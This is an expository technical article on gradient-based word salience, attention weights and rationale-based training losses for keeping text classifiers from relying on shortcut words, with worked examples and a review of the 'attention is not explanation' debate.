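# Gradient Salience and Attention Weights as Signals for Constraining Which Words a Text Model Relies On

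## What it means to constrain which words a model relies on

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or hateful or acceptable for a social media post. Its developers train it on labeled texts, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. This procedure does not determine which words it uses. For a film review, the classifier can reach the right label through words that carry the reviewer's opinion, or through words that just occur more often with one label than the other, which researchers call shortcuts. One remedy is to add to the training objective a penalty that grows when an explanation of the model's predictions disagrees with what people consider the reason for the label. The explanation can come from gradients or attention weights, both of which are fast enough to compute during training.

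A model can learn a shortcut from very few training examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The planted names appeared in only 0.3 per cent of the 24,862 training reviews. The model correctly classified 84 per cent of positive reviews with their original names, but only 54 per cent when the "negative" actor's name was swapped in. On negative reviews, the opposite swap reduced accuracy from 70 to 33 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of planted names to 1 per cent, the model misclassified every review containing the name associated with the opposite label.

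Ordinary training does not prevent this, because it minimises the average error over all training texts, and any correlation that lowers the average helps. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, repeated the actor test with a different model and got an accuracy of 0.870 when the name agreed with the label, 0.759 on unmodified reviews and 0.574 when the name pointed to the wrong label. They also showed that testing on data with the same bias as the training data can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. In a task of telling helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, they inserted tokens that agreed with the label in most training texts. The classifier scored 0.814 on held-out reviews with the same bias, but 0.117, far below guessing, when they reversed the association.

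Counting which words go with which labels can reveal possible shortcuts in the data, but it does not prove that a model uses them. In MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that annotators labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, the odds of "contradiction" are almost three times as high when the word "never" occurs. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten such patterns by having a language model edit each one out while keeping the relation between the sentences, then measuring how far the probability of the associated label fell. The test confirmed nine of the patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same pairs. One pattern with an odds ratio above 10 was not confirmed for either. Because reliance is a property of the trained model, constraining it requires a measurement taken from the model, in a form that training can use.

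### Embeddings, gradients and attention

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The list may have 300 entries or many more. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on these lists, which produces a probability for each label.

The gradient of an output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. A word enters the model as an embedding of *d* numbers, so its gradient is a list of *d* derivatives. The further these derivatives are from zero, the more a small shift in the embedding can change the prediction. *Saliency Learning* (Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues, 2019) treats them as a clue to where the model draws the evidence for its prediction. The derivatives reflect the whole computation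 between the embedding and the output, but they describe only small shifts, and a small shift from the embedding of "riveting" does not normally reach the embedding of another word.

Attention is a weighted average. At each position in the text an attention layer combines vectors from the available positions into a new one,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is the vector at position *i* and the attention weights aᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three positions, the first supplies most of the result, provided that the vectors are of similar size. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes several such averages side by side in every layer, each by its own "attention head". A single attention weight therefore belongs to one head in one layer.

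In the actor experiment, the attention weights showed only part of how the shortcut worked. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the shortcut in GPT-2 and found a head near the top of the model that put more weight on the planted names than on random names and pushed the output towards a label. The weights determined how much each position's vector contributed to the head's average, but the content of those vectors depended on earlier layers outside the attention mechanism, especially the first, which had added information about the actor to the name's vector.

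Gradients and attention weights can both yield *word salience*, a score for each input word that measures how much the word matters to the model's output. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) writes these scores as a vector s = (s₁, …, sₙ) for a text of *n* words. Any procedure that produces such a vector is an attribution method. If the model splits words into pieces, researchers first combine the scores of the pieces, because people mark whole words.

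### Rationales from people and from word lists

Humans supply the *rationale*, the set of input words marked as the reason for the label. It is usually a binary vector z = (z₁, …, zₙ), with zᵢ = 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. Annotators can mark the words text by text, which is slow and expensive. A program can instead create a *distantly labelled rationale* by applying a rule or word list to the whole dataset at once.

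Huang and colleagues compare an expert's scores with those from a word list, using a sentence from a film review. The sentence begins "Painful to watch, but viewers willing to take a chance" and goes on to promise those viewers two of the year's most "accomplished and riveting" performances. The expert scored the important words. The word list contained terms with strong positive or negative sentiment, and every word in the sentence that matched one received a 1.

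| Word | Expert's score | Mark from the word list |
|---|---|---|
| Painful | 0.1 | 1 |
| but | 0.7 | 0 |
| rewarded | 0.6 | 0 |
| accomplished | 0.6 | 0 |
| riveting | 0.9 | 1 |

The expert's scores reflect the argument of the sentence. "But" reverses the verdict, so it scores nearly as high as "riveting", while "Painful" scores low because it belongs to a concession that the critic then overrides. The word list doesn't capture that structure. If the two matched words share the credit equally, "Painful" receives half of it, compared with about 3 per cent of the expert's total. Such rationales have two defects, which Huang and colleagues call insufficiency (important words go unmarked) and indiscrimination (marked words count equally whether or not they help in the sentence at hand).

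Rationales for the same collection of texts can differ widely depending on their source. Huang and colleagues used a word list to mark rationales in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences. The list marked an average of 0.85 words per sentence, in sentences of about 19 words, and matched nothing in 43 per cent of the training sentences. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) used the same collection but derived its rationales from people's ratings of individual phrases, which marked 46 per cent of the tokens. Although both sets are called rationales, a model that conforms to one would behave rather differently from a model that conforms to the other.

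A middle option between careful annotation and word lists is to reuse labels that people made for another purpose. Ghaeini and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise sentences that report an event, and used as the rationale the words that earlier annotators had marked as event triggers, such as "attack" or "trial". Annotation by hand can also be imprecise. Where several people had marked the same post in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, Kamp and colleagues could use either the words that anyone had marked or only those that everyone had marked, and they ran both versions.

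A zero in z is also harder to interpret than a one. Ghaeini and colleagues note that annotators can fairly easily pick out words that support a label, but can seldom say that a word is completely irrelevant, even a stop word like "the". A zero can therefore mean either that the word plays no part or that nobody marked it, and a penalty on all salience outside the rationale doesn't distinguish between the two.

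### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of a model's prediction is *faithful* if it reflects what the model used, and *plausible* if it agrees with what people consider the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing them is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning, which may be worse than having no explanation.

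They therefore argue that people's opinion of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether it matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Comparison with a human rationale has the same limit. If a classifier relies on an actor's name, a faithful explanation would highlight the name and score badly against the rationale, and that low score would be the useful finding.

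Jacovi and Goldberg also advise asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation compresses the model's computation, so some mismatch is unavoidable and critics can always find a counterexample. The degree of faithfulness is still hard to establish, because nobody observes the model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary between tasks and models.

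### The joint objective

Training with a rationale combines two losses:

L = L_class + λ · L_expl(s, z)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It falls as that probability rises, regardless of which words the model relied on. The second term is the explanation loss, which compares the model's word salience s with the rationale z and is lower when they agree. Its form depends on the signal and on how strictly the designer wants s to match z. Since s depends on the model's parameters, training can lower this term by changing them. The rationale is needed only during training; afterwards the classifier receives the text alone.

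The number λ sets the weight of the explanation loss relative to the classification loss. At zero, the objective reduces to ordinary training, and at a high value the model may match the rationale but label less accurately. No theory determines the right value. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) computed the explanation loss on gradient-based scores, on attention weights and on a third kind of explanation. They tried nine values of λ from 0.001 to 10 and selected by F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on validation data. F1 measures only classification, so selecting by it can favour a λ that barely changes the explanation.

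Many designs also omit the second term for some texts. An inoffensive post, for example, has no words that make it hateful for annotators to mark. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection (2025)* applies the explanation loss, here on attention weights, only to posts labelled offensive or hateful for which annotators supplied a rationale. Huang and colleagues likewise skip sentences without a match in the word list, so more than two fifths of the film-review training data does not directly constrain word salience.

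A rationale adds information that the labels lack, and other remedies for shortcuts get their additional information from other sources. Grunenwald and colleagues studied a method that needs no marked words but requires training data divided into sources in which the shortcut varies in strength. The method penalises relationships that do not hold equally well in all the sources. In the actor test, a strong penalty of this kind raised accuracy with misleading names from 0.574 to 0.671 but lowered accuracy on unmodified reviews from 0.759 to 0.716. A penalty on explanations is more specific, since it applies to identified words, but it affects the model's behaviour less directly.

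A made-up case shows where that route can fail. Three classifiers all give the correct label of a favourable review a probability of 0.9, so each has a classification loss of 0.105. The explanation loss is the share of word salience that falls outside the rationale, and it is weighted by λ = 0.5. Classifier A relies on "riveting", a rationale word, and 0.2 of its salience falls outside the rationale, so its total loss is 0.205. Classifier B relies on the lead actor's name, and its salience reflects this, with 0.9 outside the rationale and a total loss of 0.555. Training will favour A over B, as intended. Classifier C relies on the actor's name exactly as B does, but only 0.2 of its salience falls outside the rationale. Its total loss is therefore 0.205, the same as A's, so the objective gives no preference for A over C.

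The whole approach depends on whether training produces A or C. The loss acts on an explanation, so it changes the model's reliance only as far as the explanation tracks that reliance. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, therefore treat better agreement between the guided explanation (the one inside the loss) and the rationale as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model now uses the marked words. Evidence that gradients or attention weights are faithful in an ordinarily trained model is not sufficient either, because ordinary training puts no pressure on the explanation, whereas the explanation loss rewards any parameter change that brings the explanation closer to the rationale.

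## Computing gradient salience and comparing it with attention

To compute gradient salience for a text, a developer picks one output of the model, differentiates it with respect to each word's embedding, reduces each word's derivatives to a single number and divides that number by the total for all words. Attention weights need no extra computation because the model already calculates them when making its prediction. The gradient procedure is short, but it leaves several choices to the developer, and some produce scores that miss the words the model relied on.

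### From an output to a score for each word

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To compute gradient salience, a developer can differentiate a logit, a probability or the classification loss.

Many researchers compute gradient salience from the logit of a single label. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show why this is risky in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quantity g(x) to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. But it also adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient, and g can be any function of the input. Two classifiers can therefore give the same probabilities for every possible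 text and have completely different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this fact to radically change an image classifier's heatmap without changing its output.

This matters more when the gradient is part of an explanation loss. If that loss uses the gradient of one logit, training could in principle lower the loss by learning a suitable g. The result would be classifier C from the previous section, whose salience matches the rationale even though it relies on the actor's name as much as before. Using the gradient of the classification loss, of a probability or of the difference between two logits prevents this particular failure, because g cancels. With only two labels, these three options give identical normalised salience, because each gradient equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by a factor that is the same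 for every word in the text.

Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to work out how to adjust the parameters, also computes the derivatives for gradient salience. It starts at the chosen output f and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the embeddings. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the words. For word *i* with embedding xᵢ, the result is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the list of *d* derivatives of f with respect to the components of xᵢ.

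Huang and colleagues reduce this list to one number with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, and then normalise:

gᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖₁

sᵢ = gᵢ / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Suppose a word has the derivatives 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. Its L1 norm is 0.7, and its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is 0.44. The plain mean is only 0.03 because 0.3 and −0.3 cancel. If the other two words in the text have L1 norms of 0.2 and 0.1, the normalised scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Like attention weights, these scores are never negative and add up to 1. Huang and colleagues therefore expect their losses to work with attention too, but leave that to future work. Normalising also discards the overall size of the gradients, so a text in which the output barely responds to any word can get the same scores as one in which it responds strongly.

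Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested how much these choices matter, using models whose deciding words they knew. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts, labelled those copies according to the tokens alone, and trained models on a mix of altered and ordinary texts. One model was BERT, a transformer, and the other was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in sequence and carries a running state from word to word. Both labelled new texts containing the tokens almost perfectly, while models trained without the altered texts scored 50 per cent on them. The planted tokens therefore decided the predictions, so a faithful attribution method should rank them first.

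For BERT, the L1 and L2 norms did equally well. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, 87 to 100 per cent of the tokens they ranked highest were planted, compared with only 34 to 46 per cent for the mean. Switching between logits and probabilities made little difference to any plain gradient score, as one would expect with two labels. A report that "gradients" failed or succeeded is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers reduced the *d* derivatives to one number.

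### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to small shifts in a word's embedding. It does not account for the embedding's size or direction. For example, if a linear model multiplies a feature by 5 and the feature is 0, the output is sensitive to the feature even though the feature contributes nothing to it.

Gradient×input estimates the contribution. It is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

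cᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ

If the word with derivatives 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1 has the embedding (1, 2, 0), its gradient×input is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.3. The negative sign means the word pushes the output down, which the gradient's norm of 0.7 doesn't show. The formula comes from a linear approximation of the model. If the output changed at a constant rate as the embedding shrank to zero, it would fall by exactly cᵢ, but for a curved function cᵢ is only an estimate of that change.

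Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue for distinguishing the two quantities, because an output can be sensitive to changes at a position even if the word there wasn't important. The two can rank words very differently. Bastings and colleagues give a film review sentence in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from the L2 norm and the lowest from gradient×input, for the same BERT model and the same prediction. A developer who suspects that the model has learned to associate particular names with a label would find support in the L2 norm but struggle to interpret the gradient×input score.

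The sign also affects how easily a score can be used in training. A rationale marks words as relevant without recording whether they count for or against a prediction, so a norm can be compared directly with z. Using gradient×input requires first deciding whether a rationale word with a large negative contribution satisfies or violates the constraint.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient norm and gradient×input both use the gradient at the text itself, which can be zero even for a word that decided the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2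 raises the output from 0 to 1.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes saturation as a flattening of the model's output around the input. A sentiment classifier can become saturated when a review contains several strongly positive words. A small change to any one of them then has little effect on the output, so their gradients shrink. Normalising corrects for this only if all the gradients shrink by the same factor. If the flattening affects some words more than others, the saturated words lose part of their share of the salience to the rest.

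Integrated gradients avoid the problem by collecting gradients along a path instead of at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input b, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the points b + t(x − b), for t from 0 to 1)

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions to all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(b), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Gradient×input does not guarantee this. Completeness also lets the developer check the arithmetic, since a computer can only average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the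 sum within 5 per cent of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks," which introduced integrated gradients, tests the method on a network trained to recognise what type of answer a question calls for. The method mostly highlighted sensible phrases, such as "how many" for numeric answers, but it also picked out "charles" as a trigger for yes-or-no questions.

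The weak point of integrated gradients for text is the baseline, an input meant to contain no information. A black image can serve for pictures, but no sentence is a natural equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no word, on the ground that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In the planted-token tests on BERT, Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients with this baseline did no better than plain gradient×input. Both did poorly, with planted tokens making up only 29 to 59 per cent of the top-ranked tokens. Using the embedding of BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, raised this to between 47 and 99 per cent. That was still well below the plain gradient norm, and increasing the number of interpolation points from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Despite its theoretical advantage, integrated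 gradients did not detect shortcuts better in this model, and it takes many times as much computation.

### The case for gradients

Huang and colleagues base their explanation loss on gradients because gradient scores are easy to obtain and "model-agnostic", meaning they do not depend on a particular model design. The scores are also differentiable with respect to the model's parameters, as an explanation loss requires. They choose the plain norm from among the gradient methods because it requires the least computation and is, in their view, effective enough.

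Attention weights and gradients are both differentiable in the model's parameters, so differentiability is no reason to prefer gradients. Attention weights also take less computation, because they need only the forward pass that produces the prediction, while a gradient needs a backward pass as well. Plain gradients take less computation than integrated gradients, which repeat both passes for every point on the path, and less than removing words one at a time, which takes *n* + 1 forward passes for a text of *n* words.

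The main remaining claim, that gradient salience is "model-agnostic", holds only in a limited sense. Gradient salience requires access to the model's internals for backpropagation, so it cannot be computed for a classifier that a company offers as an online service without revealing its parameters. A method that only removes words and measures the change in output can run on any classifier, including that one. Gradient salience also requires an input that can vary continuously. It therefore works for neural networks, which represent words as embeddings, but not for a decision tree that checks which words occur. These requirements add little burden for someone training the model, since training a neural network by gradient descent already involves both.

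Gradient salience can be used with more kinds of neural network than attention can. It needs no attention layer, so it works on an LSTM or a convolutional network, which detects short sequences of words, as well as on a transformer. Huang and colleagues could have used either signal, because their classifier was a convolutional network with an attention layer near the top. Gradients also depend only on the function that the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must have equal gradients, even if they compute those outputs differently. Such networks can still have different attention weights, because those weights are part of the implementation.

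Bastings and Filippova argue from the purpose of the explanation. They observe that in most research on attention as explanation, the goal is to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the implied user is a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Attribution methods are designed for this goal, and most of them trace the computation from the word embeddings to the output. An attention weight describes only one intermediate point, where the vector at a word's position may already contain information from other words. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised a related objection about LSTMs with attention, in which a word can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state.

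Some research on attention had judged it against gradients. Jain and Wallace, for instance, tested attention weights partly by their correlation with gradient-based scores. Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who trusts gradients enough to judge attention by them would not use the gradients directly. They answer the objection that attention is easier to extract by saying that computing the gradient takes one line of code in a common programming framework and that one extra backward pass is still very efficient.

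Bastings and Filippova's argument is strong for the goal and user they specify. It shows that gradient methods are designed to measure the right quantity, though they may still measure it inaccurately. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular attribution method and mention evidence that some are unreliable. They add that a list of per-word scores explains a prediction only in a very narrow sense, because it omits how the words interact. Their argument also concerns a developer who inspects a finished model, whereas someone who trains with an explanation loss needs a signal that stays informative while the model is trained to make it match the rationale.

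Bastings and Filippova also give reasons to keep studying attention. Researchers can study what individual attention heads do, which concerns the model's mechanism rather than input words. Others have trained heads to follow the grammatical structure of sentences. An earlier analysis summarised in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that attention in a transformer language model matches grammatical dependencies best in the middle layers, with different heads specialising in different relations. Attention's usefulness can also depend on the user. In one experiment that Bastings and Filippova cite, people completed a task faster with attention trained on human rationales than with random attention or attention learned without rationales.

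The Grad-SAM method combines the two signals. It differentiates the output with respect to the attention weights, sets negative derivatives to zero and multiplies the rest by the corresponding weights. A position then scores highly only if it receives attention and more attention to it would raise the output.

### One attention layer worked through

In a model with a single attention layer, one can write the gradient in terms of the attention weights and see exactly where the two signals part. Let the layer compare each word's embedding xᵢ with a fixed query vector q, turn the resulting scores into attention weights with softmax, and average. A readout vector w then converts the average into a single output y:

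aᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

y = Σᵢ aᵢ (w·xᵢ)

The output is a weighted average of the words' values. The query determines how much weight each word gets, and the word's value, w·xᵢ, is what it adds to the output per unit of weight.

Changing xᵢ affects y in two ways. It changes the word's value, which contributes aᵢw to the gradient. It also changes the weights. A higher score for word *i* raises its own weight at the rate aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) and lowers the weight of every other word *j* at the rate aᵢaⱼ. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives aᵢ(w·xᵢ − y), in the direction of q. Altogether,

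∂y/∂xᵢ = aᵢw + aᵢ(w·xᵢ − y)q.

The attention weight multiplies the entire expression. If a word's value equals the current average y, giving that word more weight does not change y, so the expression reduces to aᵢw.

The bracket (w·xᵢ − y) is directly related to the effect of removing a word. When word *i* is removed, the other words share its weight in proportion to their own, and y falls by aᵢ(w·xᵢ − y)/(1 − aᵢ). Removing a word therefore changes y substantially only if the word has both a substantial weight and a value far from the average.

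In a numerical example, w = (1, 0), q = (0, 1) and the three words have embeddings x₁ = (2, 0), x₂ = (−1, 1) and x₃ = (0, 2). Their scores against the query are 0, 1 and 2, and their values are 2, −1 and 0. The output y is −0.065. The integrated gradients use a baseline of zeros.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Gradient norm (L1) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
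| Gradient norm, normalised | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Gradient×input | 0.18 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| Change in y when the word is removed | −0.20 | +0.30 | −0.13 |

Attention and the gradient norm both rank word 3 first. Removal and the absolute value of gradient×input both rank word 2 first and word 3 last. The signs in the removal row are reversed because removing a word that lowers y makes y rise. Word 3 gets two thirds of the attention, but its value is 0, close to the average, so removing it would change the output little. Word 2 gets a quarter of the attention and lowers the output.

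The gradient norm fails here for the same reason as attention. Because aᵢ multiplies the whole gradient, the norm is the attention weight times a second factor, which in this example is 1 + |w·xᵢ − y|. That factor is 3.06 for word 1, 1.94 for word 2 and 1.06 for word 3. It is larger for the right words but varies much less than the attention weights, so the weights largely determine the norm. Taking the dot product with the embedding brings in the word's own value. The integrated gradients add up to y, as completeness requires when the baseline output is 0, whereas the gradient×input scores add up to −0.21.

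The example is also the most favorable case for attention. No earlier layer mixes the words, so each attention weight belongs to exactly one word and the objection about mixed representations does not apply. The ranking is still wrong, because the weights carry no information about w.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, prove the same result for a more realistic layer. Their model has several heads, encodes each word's position, and takes its query from a special classification token at the start of the text. Their gradient has the two terms derived above, averaged over the heads, but learned matrices replace w, and a scaled product of the query and another matrix replaces q. They conclude that the gradient is, to a first approximation, linear in the attention weights, which partly explains why experiments find some correlation between the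 two. They also see an advantage in the gradient's including the final linear layer, because that layer can turn a large positive attention weight into evidence against a label. In their example review, "popular" ranks first by attention weight, whether they average over the heads or take the maximum, but no other method ranks it first.

Lopardo and colleagues also analyse LIME, a method that replaces many random subsets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, a word's LIME score is approximately proportional to its attention weight times its value, minus the same product for the placeholder. If the final layer reduces a word's value to zero, as it does for word 3, the word's own term is zero however large its attention weight. Removing word 3 still changes y by 0.13, but only because it held most of the weight in a three-word text, so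 removing it more than doubles the influence of the other two words. In a long text, no ordinary word holds that much of the weight.

The mathematics covers one layer without the non-linear steps of practical transformers, and Lopardo and colleagues caution that the linear relation may not hold in deeper models. For one review in a six-layer classifier, they found a correlation of −0.42 between LIME scores and first-layer attention, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. The attention weights thus had some relation to the size of a word's effect but could not show its direction, though a single review is weak evidence.

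In the planted-token tests of Bastings and colleagues, the better gradient score depended on the model, so the example does not show that gradient×input is better in general. For BERT, the norm found nearly all the planted tokens, while gradient×input usually found fewer than half. For the LSTM, the order was mostly reversed. Gradient×input found every single-token shortcut and between 35 and 92 per cent of the tokens in two-token shortcuts, for which the norm stayed at 50 to 56 per cent. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. They also took all their results from a single training run per model. Gradient salience is therefore "model-agnostic" only in the sense that a developer can compute it on different models. The planted-token test is a fairly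 easy way to find out which version works on a given model.

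## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

By 2019, researchers often displayed attention weights as a heatmap over a text and treated the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Neither held consistently for the recurrent networks they studied. Critics accepted many of the measurements but disputed the conclusions drawn from them.

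### Comparing attention with gradients and word removal

The main model in these experiments is a bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, which reads the text once in each direction and produces a vector, called a hidden state, at every position. One attention layer averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each hidden state can contain information from any word in the text. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained an averaging model, in which the hidden state at a position depends only on the word there. They used seven binary classification datasets (ranging from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries), four question-answering tasks, and SNLI, which contains sentence pairs with the same kinds of label as MNLI.

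For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by a gradient score and by how much removing each word changed the output. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which subtracts the number of word pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The gradient score was in effect the absolute value of gradient×input, because they differentiated with respect to the number that selects a word from the vocabulary.

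The table gives the mean τ between attention and each of the other measures for a selection of the tasks.

| | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model | Word removal, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST), negative | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb), negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Baseball or hockey posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries, negative | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
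| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Across all tasks, the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging model. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's correlations are lower because its attention weights apply to hidden states that mix many words, while the heatmap shows them as scores for single words.

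One choice in the gradient calculation contributes to the contrast. A small change to a word's embedding normally changes the attention weights too, but Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed to measure how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while the attention weights stayed as shown in the heatmap. With the weights fixed, a word's attention weight multiplies its entire gradient score in the averaging model, as in the one-layer example, so some agreement is guaranteed. In the BiLSTM, a word also affects the hidden states at other positions, so its gradient score combines the attention weights at all of those positions with its own. Jain and Wallace found a similar contrast when they removed words, which doesn't involve this choice. The correlation between the effect of removing a word and its attention weight was on average about 0.375 higher for the averaging model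 than for the BiLSTM.

Low correlation with gradients would undermine attention weights as explanations if gradients were known to be right, but Jain and Wallace say that they do not treat gradients or word removal as ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. They claim only that poor agreement with several such measures should worry anyone who relies on attention.

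Kendall's τ is also a harsh measure for this purpose because it weights all pairs of words equally, even those in which neither word matters. Suppose two methods rank the same two words first and second in a 20-word sentence and order the other 18 at random. They agree on the 37 of 190 pairs that include a top word, and on average they agree on half of the other 153, so τ averages only 0.19. Yet both methods would be equally useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model relies on the marked words.

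Jain and Wallace anticipate this objection. They reply that unimportant words should lower the correlation between gradients and word removal just as much, yet those two measures correlated better with each other than attention did with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. This reply is only partly convincing, because gradient×input estimates the effect of removing a word and so would tend to rank even the unimportant words in roughly the same order as removal does.

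*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) questions the use of any attribution method as the standard for judging another. It compares attention with five methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. For a BiLSTM, the five had an average τ of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention. For a small transformer, they agreed less with each other (0.11) than with attention (0.17). If agreement measured quality, at most one of the five could be close to correct for the transformer. The paper concludes that agreement is a poor test, partly because several different rankings may be equally faithful summaries of a complex computation, and recommends diagnostic tests instead. A longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), recommends having people check whether explanations match their intuition, but that would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

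*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) takes the opposite view, arguing that a trained model has only one true ranking of importance for a given decision, so when two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. The premise is doubtful because sensitivity and contribution are both kinds of importance and can rank the same words differently. Even if it holds, disagreement between attention and gradients does not show which is unfaithful.

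For BiLSTMs, the correlations are still evidence against attention, because the other methods agree with each other. On IMDb, Neely and colleagues found a τ of 0.65 between LIME, which replaces words, and integrated gradients. Attention's τ was only 0.20 with LIME and 0.22 with integrated gradients. Two methods that work so differently are unlikely to agree by chance, so attention weights in this model probably measure something other than the effect of individual words.

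### Changing the weights of a trained model

A more direct test is to change the attention weights and observe the prediction. Jain and Wallace held each trained model and its hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights over the positions 100 times per text, and recorded the median change in output. Many predictions barely changed, even when one position had originally held most of the weight. For one negative film review, the heatmap emphasised "waste" and the model's score was 0.01, meaning clearly negative. Shuffling the weights changed that score by a median of 0.006.

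For each text, they then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. The output could move by at most 0.01 for classification, or 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for two sets that put all their weight on different positions. The search often found weights close to that maximum. For the review above, the new weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the score stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that these two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting the attended words is misleading.

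The diabetes task was an exception. When a discharge summary showed that the patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost always indicate the disease. If attention moves away from those words, no other evidence supports the label. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) later found that equal or shuffled weights reduced F1 on the same task to 0. A recurrent model's prediction can therefore depend heavily on attention when the evidence is limited to a few words.

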